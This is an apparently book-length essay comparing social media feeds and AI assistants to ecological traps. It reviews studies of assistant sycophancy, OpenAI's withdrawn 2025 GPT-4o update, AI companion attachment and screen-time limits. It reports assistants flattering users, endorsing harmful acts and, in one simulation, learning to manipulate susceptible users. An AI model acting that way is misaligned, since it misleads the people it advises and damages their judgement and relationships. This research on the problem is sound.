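AI assistants are easier to test than feeds because researchers can instruct one version to agree with users more than another without changing the rest of the system. Most such experiments concern sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users more than it should. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants side with people who ask for personal advice and how this affects those people.

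### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on three sets of text. The first held 3,027 requests for advice. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they behaved badly, and in every post chosen, readers had blamed the writer. The third held 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model then judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

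On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. That figure seems to be in percentage points, which would make the gap larger than a relative increase of 49 per cent. For the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, while the models did so about 87 per cent of the time on average, a difference of 48 points. The models also sided with 51 per cent of the Reddit writers who had been blamed and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts.

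The Decoder, a site that covers AI news, describes one case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

These rates include only replies that took a clear side, and in two of the collections most replies did not. The median model gave a verdict on about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. When a typical assistant did give a verdict on a request for advice, it was nearly always favourable.

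### What affirmation does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict based on one of the Reddit posts and read a single reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other varied whether people believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

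| Effect of a sycophantic reply | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Conviction of being right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the live chats, sycophancy raised conviction by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered willingness to apologise or make amends by half a point. The effects may have been smaller in these chats because people already had opinions about their own quarrels. Cheng and colleagues also found that, in messages to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

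Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and trusted the sycophantic assistant 6 to 9 per cent more. They also said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions.

### Why affirmation passes for good advice

Users seem to mistake affirmation for an independent judgement. According to Stanford University (2026), participants rated the sycophantic and critical assistants as equally objective. The sycophantic assistant rarely told people outright that they were right, and tended to support them in neutral, academic language. In the experiment that varied the stated author, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

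Approval from an outsider is useful only if the outsider would have objected to bad behaviour. Suppose you have had a quarrel and think it equally likely that you were right or wrong. You ask a friend who sides with 90 per cent of people who are right and 10 per cent of people who are wrong. If the friend takes your side, your confidence that you were right should rise from 50 to 90 per cent. Now suppose you ask an assistant that sides with the same share of people who are right but 51 per cent of people who are wrong, as the models did with the Reddit writers. Its approval should raise your confidence to only 64 per cent, so you will be far too confident if you trust it as much as your friend.

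The study tested two possible remedies, making the reply sound mechanical instead of warm and telling people that an AI had written it, but neither changed the reply's effect on their judgement. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI than when told it came from a human, but it swayed them just as much. The linguist Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery makes them more self-centred and "more morally dogmatic".

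### What the experiments leave open

A trap requires a preference for the worse option. These experiments did not measure preference directly, because each participant used and rated only one kind of assistant. The sycophantic version's higher ratings suggest that people would choose it over the other.

The harm is also uncertain. For the imagined conflicts, Reddit's readers at least provided a benchmark, as they had blamed the person whose role participants played. In the live chats nobody knew who was at fault, and Cheng and colleagues said in a 2025 version of the paper that they had deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. The other assistant disapproved of what people had done instead of staying neutral, so some of the difference could come from people who apologised too readily after unfair criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version;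 they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Even if the participants were wrong to stand their ground, much of the harm would fall on the other person. A sycophantic assistant could be a trap for its user only if the user also lost something they value, such as a friendship. An intention reported minutes after a chat is weak evidence of such a loss, because many people who at first refuse to apologise may do so later.

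*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes an exchange in *Science* about Cheng and colleagues' study, which the journal had also published. In a letter titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that popular online comments and expert replies may be a poor standard for how people behave in real life, where humans are sycophantic too. Meng added that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human standard fits, because people use one assistant as an adviser, an editor and much else. They defended their standard by arguing that many people expect an assistant to be a neutral outsider, and said that judgements from paid online workers had given similar results. They left open whether close friends would be more or less affirming than the strangers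 in their comparison.

Meng is probably right that friends flatter each other, but friends also have to live with the consequences of their advice. The objection affects how unusual assistants seem compared with humans, but not the experiments, which compared one assistant with another.

### Choosing between three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, addressed both gaps in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's reasoning. The versions had no descriptive labels and came in random order. Participants then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

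Of the 500 participants, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice is much better evidence of preference than a rating, because everyone had tried all three versions and none was the default. But they had exchanged only three messages with each, and 227 people preferred a version that did not simply agree with them.

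The team tested for harm in a three-week trial with 1,364 other people. Some had no conversations with the assistant, and the rest had 12 with one version of it. The conversations were about doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do damage. The sycophantic version left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral version did (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). That difference would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of satisfaction to about the 42nd.

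Most of the other measures showed no harm. Compared with people who used the neutral version, those who used the sycophantic version spent as much time with others and felt about as well understood by them. Their mood was no worse, and they were no less humble about their opinions. But they became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI, and by the end were nearly as likely to turn to it as to friends and family. The one clear sign of harm was in social satisfaction, which Ibrahim and colleagues had listed in advance only as an exploratory measure, so that result needs replication.

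The paper suggests that the assistant changed the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant. Among users of the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction. An earlier experiment in the paper fits this explanation. After a single sycophantic conversation, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem, and felt less need to discuss it further.

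But when the team asked another 1,099 people about conflicts after one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had used the neutral version. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical assistant making people contrite.

These results resemble a severe trap, since most people picked the version that left its users slightly worse off. But the team measured choice and harm in different people. The 273 who picked the sycophantic assistant might be the people it suits, and they picked it before any harm could appear. A test for a trap would also need to let people choose again after using each version for a few weeks.

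### How users' approval gets into the model

Companies use ratings and preferences like these to train assistants and to decide which versions to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how both uses contributed to the failed GPT-4o update, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. It believes that the new signal from users' ratings, together with its other changes, weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (In simulations, training on user feedback has even taught models to manipulate the users who are most susceptible.)

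OpenAI's user trials before the release were unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, because they relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of approval. None of its other pre-launch tests was designed to track sycophancy.

The released model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users like it.

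GPT-4o kept many devoted users after the April update was withdrawn. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many of them had tried the newer model and still wanted the old one, which is better evidence of preference than heavy use. But the people who protest are the most attached, and their attachment does not show that the model was bad for them. They were also not asking for the April update, which had lasted only a few days.

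### A test of a newer model

Many of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer one, GPT-5.4-mini, under four conditions. They instructed it to put accuracy before agreement in one, to be mildly sycophantic in another, and to be strongly sycophantic in a third. In the fourth, the default, they gave it no special instructions.

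| | Accuracy first | Default | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Answers correctly while a user presses for a different answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

The default model was still quite sycophantic, and a few lines of instruction made it much less so. The tests differ from those of Cheng and colleagues, so they cannot show whether assistants have improved. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, so the most capable assistants may behave differently.

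Naveed and Fain then assigned each version to some of the 200 people who discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, and the 198 who wanted feedback on emails they had written. Users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default. Making the assistant more sycophantic than the default did not significantly improve its ratings. A company may therefore lose approval by removing flattery from the default version, but has little to gain by adding more.

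The preferred versions did no measurable harm in this study. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, and the final emails were about equally good. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed small effects. An assistant also has less opportunity to do harm when discussing plastic bans than when giving advice about a marriage.

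### Wanting a companion without liking it

People can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, so psychologists who study addiction separate "wanting", the drive to seek something out, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people keep wanting AI companions even as they enjoy them less.

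The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion and claims to have had experiences. They made five versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal at −1 to extremely warm at +1. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version about either personal matters or politics, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

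At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that trained its assistant on ratings from first conversations would greatly overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm one later.

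Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, the study's main measure of wanting. Users of the warm versions were about 6 points sadder on average than users of the cold ones, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, although they increasingly felt less understood by the AI. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending.

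Kirk and colleagues also looked at how wanting and liking changed in each person. Both rose for 45 per cent of people and fell for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 per cent wanted it more but liked it less, which the team considers a sign of developing dependence. The warm versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. One in 23 would mean a rise from roughly 21 to 25 per cent of users, so most of those who showed the pattern would probably have done so with a cold assistant too.

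People liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, at about +0.5 on the scale, while the warmest version put some of them off. Aquatic insects, by contrast, kept preferring stronger polarisation well beyond the levels found in nature. People's dislike of too much warmth protects them only if companies exceed the most attractive level, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 stood at about +0.28. Assistants could therefore become considerably more attractive before warmth began to put people off.

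Using a warm version of the assistant for a month neither improved nor worsened people's emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. People's mood rose a little after each conversation, but less as the weeks passed. Talking about personal problems left people in slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that the political conversations did some good and the personal ones had no effect. However, the team did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation groups.

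These results do not show an ecological trap, because participants did not choose their version and the warm versions did not measurably harm their health. But if people can want to return more while enjoying the assistant less, return visits are an even worse guide to welfare than they first appear.

### Companions and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial on ChatGPT, following 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment significantly changed how lonely people were, how much they socialised, or how dependent on the chatbot they became.

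People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the extra use. The trial detected no effect from these particular differences in design over a month. It had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have been better off without one.

Some studies find that AI companions help people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In another study, a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. People also underestimated how much it would help them. Underestimating a benefit is the opposite of a trap, like the bird's mistake about the restored meadow. However, a week is too short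 to show the effects over a year, especially if people stop looking for company elsewhere.

AI companions may work better as an occasional comfort than as a habit. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* describes research on students who turned to chatbots when they were lonely or in a bad mood. Those who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily grow lonelier over time. Feeling that the chatbot was a friend did not predict use, which suggests that the students used it to cope with a bad moment rather than to replace other people.

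Many people now use AI in this way. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of the British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily, mostly with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice.

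The young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this may be because lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion. Most companion users in the survey had a close friend. Of every 100 people surveyed, 33 used a companion and only about 7 lacked a strong in-person friendship. Even if all 7 used a companion, the other 26 users would have a close friend. But that friend may not be awake, or willing to listen, when the user wants to talk.

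## Can people learn their way out where animals cannot?

Animals can escape a trap without human help if natural selection changes what the species prefers, or if individuals learn from a bad choice and make a better one next time. Natural selection is far too slow to help people with feeds and assistants, so they have to learn. They have some advantages over animals, since they can warn each other, think about what they want and make plans.

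### Evolving a better preference

Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in other insects, where the young wasps develop. When a new insect species invades, native wasps sometimes lay eggs in it even though their young cannot survive there. Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance*, simulated how such wasps might evolve. The wasps can evolve to avoid the new species, or their young can evolve to survive in it.

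Avoidance has a disadvantage, because a choosy wasp that lands among the wrong insects has to start searching again. Whether the simulated wasps evolved to avoid the new host depended largely on how efficiently they found hosts and how much their preferences varied genetically. Avoidance cannot evolve by natural selection if no wasp inherits a tendency to avoid the new host.

The same problem may explain a failed attempt to breed a new preference into spider mites, plant pests that can produce a new generation every two weeks. In *Trapped by habitat choice* (2020), Mortier and Bonte gave 100 females from each of twelve populations a day to settle on either a tomato leaf or a cucumber leaf. In four populations, only the mites that chose tomato could breed. In another four, only those that chose cucumber could, and in the last four the required plant alternated. Despite this extremely strong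 selection, all three groups still tended to choose cucumber after ten generations.

At the start, females produced about as many young on cucumber as on tomato, but by the end they did better on tomato. All the mites lived on tomato between tests, which probably kept them adapted to it while chance genetic changes made them worse at living on cucumber. The trap therefore formed through changes in the mites, while the plants stayed the same. It did little damage because the mites only met cucumber during tests.

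Mortier and Bonte suspect that their mites had too little inherited variation in preference. But mites raised on cucumber chose it more often than mites raised on tomato did. A trap that depends on upbringing should fade, because some animals will land on the better plant by mistake and their young will then prefer it.

Ten human generations would take about 250 years, and a company can change a feed in an afternoon.

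### Why experience often fails to teach

Nearly all animals can learn, but Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* that the mistakes behind traps are often especially hard to learn from. To learn from one, an animal has to notice a cue, respond to it, experience the result and connect that result with its choice.

An animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it, or correct a choice it makes only once. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road has no second clutch to lay elsewhere. Other animals survive but never see the result. A frog may leave a pond after laying her eggs, so she doesn't find out that it dried up and killed the tadpoles. Sometimes the result comes too late for the animal to tell what caused it, as when it falls ill some time after feeding beside a sick companion.

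Even prompt results can be ambiguous. If a food source has always been unreliable but good on average, an animal may treat a run of bad days as bad luck and keep coming back after the source has become permanently worse. An animal also cannot learn about a better option it never tries. According to Greggor and colleagues, animals should be readier to try unfamiliar things if, in their species' past, such things were sometimes excellent and trying them had few downsides. It also helps if conditions changed at a moderate pace, because what an animal learns is soon out of date if they change too fast, and there is little to discover if they hardly change.

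Learning can also create a trap. Some gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which is poor food for their chicks. To escape, a gannet would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it.

Red-necked grebes, which are diving waterbirds, can notice a mistake and still repeat it. In *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive* (2021), Kloskowski studied grebes on carp ponds in eastern Poland. Farmers stock some ponds with newly hatched carp, which are too small for grebes to eat in spring but grow into good food for the chicks. They stock others with year-old carp. The smaller of these are good food for adult grebes in spring, but the fish soon grow too big for the chicks to eat and deprive them of other prey, so many broods there fail.

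The grebes follow a sensible rule of staying after a good year and moving after a bad one. In the 93 year-to-year decisions that Kloskowski recorded for marked birds, they left good ponds in 12 of 53 cases and bad ponds in 33 of 40. Kloskowski also saw 16 birds from bad ponds scouting other ponds during or just after the breeding season, and 13 of them nested the following year on a pond they had visited.

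But farmers often changed the fish between years, so birds that had correctly learned which ponds were good could still choose a bad one the next year. Of the 33 moves away from bad ponds, 25 were to ponds that had been good the year before, but only 7 were to ponds that were good in the new year. Staying would have given the birds a good pond in 18 of the 33 cases, because the ponds they left had improved. The birds that Kloskowski could follow raised no more young after moving than those that stayed, though others may have left the study area and done better elsewhere.

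### Which of these obstacles do users face?

People are much better placed than mayflies to recover from a bad choice, because a bad evening on a feed is rarely fatal and the user can choose differently the next day. But some decisions that people bring to an assistant are harder to reverse. Someone who ends a marriage on bad advice, for example, may not be able to undo it.

Delay and ambiguity are more serious obstacles. The average benefit of leaving Facebook was so small that only a very large experiment could measure it. Few people could detect such a small change in their own mood, which also depends on work, sleep and family. A harm this small is less important, but it can last for years because nobody notices it.

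Unreliable rewards make it harder to notice that a feed has become worse. If a feed has always disappointed a user on one evening in ten, three disappointing evenings in a row would happen by chance only one time in a thousand, so the user would have good reason to think that something had changed. If it has always disappointed them on half of evenings, three in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, and would be only weak evidence of a change.

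Many users have also never given the alternative a fair trial. Someone who has used the ranked feed since joining has nothing to compare it with. A short trial can mislead too, because the urge to return to a habit is strongest in the first days after giving it up. Like the grebes, users may also rely on old information. Someone who found an assistant frank and sensible last year may still trust it after an update makes it more flattering.

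People can get round some of these problems by hearing about the harm from others, without suffering it themselves. Animals learn from each other too, but *Counter-Culture* (Barrett, Zepeda et al., 2019) shows that this can spread outdated habits as easily as useful ones. In the paper's model, some animals try new behaviour and the rest copy the previous generation. If nine in ten are copiers and new behaviour works half the time, only 5 per cent of the animals behave in a way that suits the environment just after it changes. If the share of copiers stays the same, the population takes seven generations to get halfway to the best it can achieve, compared with one generation if only half are copiers.

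People can also pass on reasons and statistics, so a user can learn from a study of strangers. But people mostly see their friends using the app, and they may copy that and ignore the study's warning.

### Limits that people set for themselves

People who expect to be tempted can take steps beforehand to resist. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people want to restrict their own social media use and whether such restrictions work. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

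At the start, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and almost all the rest said they used them too much. On average, those who wanted to cut down wanted to do so by about a third.

The economists randomly gave some participants a tool to set daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people chose their limits before they faced the temptation. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89 per cent set limits strict enough to restrict their usual use at some point, and 78 per cent still had such limits at the end of the study. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

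If people had kept strictly to their limits, their use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level. The actual fall was much smaller, mainly because many participants could postpone a limit when they reached it, and did. They spent about half of the time they saved on other phone apps.

On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. About 58 per cent would give up some money, and 20 per cent would give up more than $10. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay to restrict their own future choices.

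Sugden, who doubts that people have a rational self hidden inside them, might ask why a decision made one day should count for more than one made the next. A partial answer is that most participants kept their limits for weeks, though they could have removed them on any day of the study.

### How much use comes from weak self-control?

Allcott and colleagues also tested how far social media is a habit, and found that using it less for a while made people want it less later. They paid a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, the group still used social media for 19 minutes a day less than the unpaid group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

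Habit worsens the effect of a lapse in self-control, since each unwanted minute today makes the apps more appealing tomorrow. The economists used a model to estimate the combined effect. They assumed that the limits had removed the whole self-control problem, which is a cautious assumption because people often postponed the limits. In the model, use fell immediately by 22 minutes a day. As the habit weakened, use would fall further and settle 48 minutes a day below its original level. By this estimate, weak self-control causes 31 per cent of the use of these apps.

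The 31 per cent figure depends on the model, including its assumption about how fast habits fade. The participants had volunteered for a study of screen time during the first months of the pandemic, although weighting the results to resemble the American population raised the estimate. Short videos have also become much more popular since then. The effect varies widely between people. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026), weak self-control accounts for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

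The brief puts the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year, which totals $20.3 billion a year for all American social media users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. By these figures, people would gain from using social media less but lose from giving it up, like Kleinberg's user whose feed is moreish but still worth opening. However, the estimates of a platform's worth are based on people's own choices, which may be mistaken.

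Participants predicted their own behaviour well. After the surveys reminded them of their recent use, they predicted their use over the next three weeks, and those with neither limits nor payments underestimated it by only 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. People expected the payments to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, and the actual reduction was 56. They also correctly expected part of the reduction to last after the payments ended.

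But they hardly acted on this knowledge. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting down early could have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn. In those three weeks their use fell by only about 5 minutes a day, and even this may have been due to chance. The drop was 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

### Do limits work outside an experiment?

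The surveys in this experiment guided participants through setting limits that matched the screen time they wanted. Most phones and large platforms already offer time limits, but people rarely use them, partly because the settings are hard to find. Apple's and Google's built-in tools also let users override a limit immediately. The experiment tested a good tool combined with help in using it, so simply adding another setting to a menu would probably achieve less.

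A limit that is easy to override may not restrain anyone, but if people cannot override it when they have a good reason to use an app, they may give up on limits altogether. A short delay might be a good compromise. Someone who has to wait two minutes before continuing is deciding about a moment slightly in the future, when the temptation may have faded. Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen make users pause in this way before another app opens.

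Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different versions of the limits. Some could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Their 2026 brief describes this comparison, but the results have not yet appeared. There is good evidence that limits can help adults who want them, but little so far on how strict the limits should be.

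### How far ahead must a user plan to steer a feed?

Users can try to change what the software shows them instead of restricting themselves. Animals cannot do the equivalent, since a mayfly has no way to make a road reflect less light. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* works out when a user can do this. It builds on the two-system model of users, with the reflective system deciding whether to accept a recommendation and the impulsive one deciding how long to stay.

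Suppose someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. The service earns more when people listen longer, and everyone who starts on the singer listens longer than they would to calm music. Some users really do want the singer, but the software cannot observe which ones. It observes only whether a user accepts each recommendation, and uses this to estimate what will keep them listening.

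The user can signal a preference for calm music by refusing the singer. But each refusal has a cost, because the singer is still better than nothing. Write $r_b$ for the value to the user of a calm recommendation, $r_a$ for the lower value of the singer, and $\gamma$ for how much the user cares about the next recommendation relative to the current one. Accepting the singer gives the user $r_a$ every time. Refusing gives nothing now but $r_b$ every time afterwards, which is better if $\gamma r_b$ is greater than $r_a$. We can restate this as a condition on the user's planning horizon, which is roughly the number of recommendations ahead that the user takes into account:

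$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the user has to look more than five recommendations ahead to steer the software away from the singer. If the singer is worth 9.5, the number rises to 20, and if the singer is worth only 2, it falls to 1.25. Steering therefore takes more patience when the recommendation is almost as good as what the user wants. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps accepting the singer, and the software keeps recommending it.

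The condition applies when a singer's popularity with other users is strong evidence that a given user will want the singer too. If enough users prefer calm music, the software will recommend it with little further evidence.

A "not interested" button can reduce the burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Pressing it signals what the user wants, so the user no longer has to refuse the singer every time to show it. Suppose pressing the button makes the user worse off by 0.5 and people listen to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. In the first example, the required horizon then falls from 5 recommendations to 3.25.

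But the button helps least when the tempting content is hardest to leave. If people listen to the singer ten times as long, the horizon falls only from 5 to 4.85. The software gains so much from each acceptance that the user still has to refuse the singer more than 90% of the time.

These results are purely theoretical. They assume that users know how much they will value each item and can always refuse one when they decide to, and that the software accurately models users' strategies. In Allcott's experiment, people barely prepared for a payment they knew was three weeks away, so many users may not plan far enough ahead to steer a feed. The comparison is loose, though, because five recommendations may take only a few minutes.

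### Knowing better and choosing worse

A mayfly that mistakes a road for water cannot question its mistake, but a person can read about the effects of social media, decide to spend less time on it and set a limit. This ability to reflect might seem to make the comparison with ecological traps useless.

Many people know that scrolling is bad for them and keep doing it. Their problem is self-control, whereas a misleading cue draws in the mayfly. A better cue might save the mayfly, but a person who already knows the facts may need a limit or a delay.

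Allcott's experiment suggests that weak self-control is a bigger problem for feeds than mistaken predictions of use. People underestimated their future use by 6 minutes a day, while weak self-control added 48 minutes. If the mistaken predictions had been the only problem, reminding people of their past use should have solved most of it.

However, the experiment measured how well people predicted their use, not how well they understood its effects on them. Someone may know they will spend two hours on Instagram tonight without knowing how it will affect their sleep or their opinion of themselves. X users underestimated how much the ranked feed clashed with their values, which means they lacked accurate information about it.

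Misinformation seems more important for AI assistants. The people who received flattering advice about their quarrels thought it was as objective as critical advice. A time limit would not have helped them, because they did not know anything was wrong. They were closer to the mayfly than to someone who scrolls past midnight and regrets it. AI companions may involve both problems, since some people want to return to them more while enjoying them less.

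A failure of control can still meet Robertson and Hutto's definition of a trap, which depends on what the animal chooses, not on what it knows. Someone who repeatedly picks the feed over an available book that would do them more good has chosen the worse option, as the definition requires. The usual explanation, that the cue deceives the animal, does not fit this case, because the cue still triggers the person's behaviour but no longer deceives them.

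Animals can also have trouble controlling their responses. Greggor and colleagues report that animals that are better at suppressing a habitual response tend to be better at learning when a reward has moved. They count people's attraction to sugar and fat as an evolutionary trap, and most people who eat too much cake know that it contains both.

Demand for limits reveals only the users who know they have a problem. In Allcott's study, 42 per cent of people were content with their phone use, and a similar share would not give up any money for the limits. Many of them are probably right that their use suits them, but others may be worse off without realising it and would give the same answers. If any users are trapped the way mayflies are, they are more likely to be in this group than among the people who ask for help.

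## What changes when the trap is built on purpose and adapts to its user?

The company behind a feed earns money from the people the feed attracts, and keeps changing the software according to how they respond. A road that attracts mayflies gains nothing when they land on it, and does not become more attractive because thousands have landed. These differences may make a feed more like a predator's lure or a parasite than like a road.

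Biologists already distinguish accidental traps from lures. In *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017) classify mimicry as deception because one animal sends another false information. An accidental trap has no sender, but they add that a trap can become deception when people set it deliberately.

### Lures, cuckoos and parasites

Some predators attract prey by resembling something the prey wants, a strategy biologists call aggressive mimicry. Female *Photuris* fireflies in North America answer the flashes of males of other species by imitating the reply of those species' females, then eat the males that come. The males can't protect themselves by ignoring every reply, because then they would never mate. Robertson and colleagues make a similar point about fishing, noting that the vast majority of worms have no hook in them.

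Mimicry is a good model of a fake profile, or of a headline that promises a story the article doesn't contain. It is a poor model of a whole feed, because most of what a feed shows is what it appears to be, such as a photograph from a friend. A firefly also needs to fool each male only once, whereas a company needs its users to keep coming back.

Brood parasites can exploit their hosts for weeks. A cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird such as a reed warbler, and the chick pushes out the warbler's own eggs. The warblers feed the chick partly because its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry chicks. An AI companion whose messages express loneliness, or sadness when the user leaves, appeals to a similar readiness to care. Unlike the warblers, which get nothing in return, many users of AI companions get some comfort.

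Cuckoos and their hosts also evolve in response to each other. Warblers that throw out odd-looking eggs raise more young, so the habit spreads, and then cuckoos whose eggs look more like warbler eggs do better. Asphalt doesn't adapt to mayflies in this way, so if mayflies evolved to avoid it, the trap would be gone.

A user who learns to ignore one kind of notification, by contrast, may soon receive another kind. This can happen without the company planning it, if it shows two versions to random groups of users, keeps whichever holds attention better, and runs another test the next week. The grebes' knowledge of the carp ponds also went out of date, but only because the farmers changed the fish for their own reasons, whereas repeated testing for engagement tends to undo exactly what users have learned.

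In *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks argue that people's relationship with their phones began as mutualism, in which both sides benefit, and has partly turned into parasitism. They compare it to the relationship between reef fish and the small wrasse that clean parasites off their skin. A wrasse sometimes cheats by biting its client, and the client chases it or goes elsewhere. This deters most cleaners from cheating, but it works only because the client can feel the bite.

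A parasite by definition harms its host on balance, so calling a feed parasitic requires the same evidence of harm as calling it a trap. For adults, the experiments on leaving Facebook and X's ranked feed provide little such evidence. The parasite model explains who benefits from a feed and why it keeps changing, but it gives no new reason to think users are worse off.

### Traps that people set for pests

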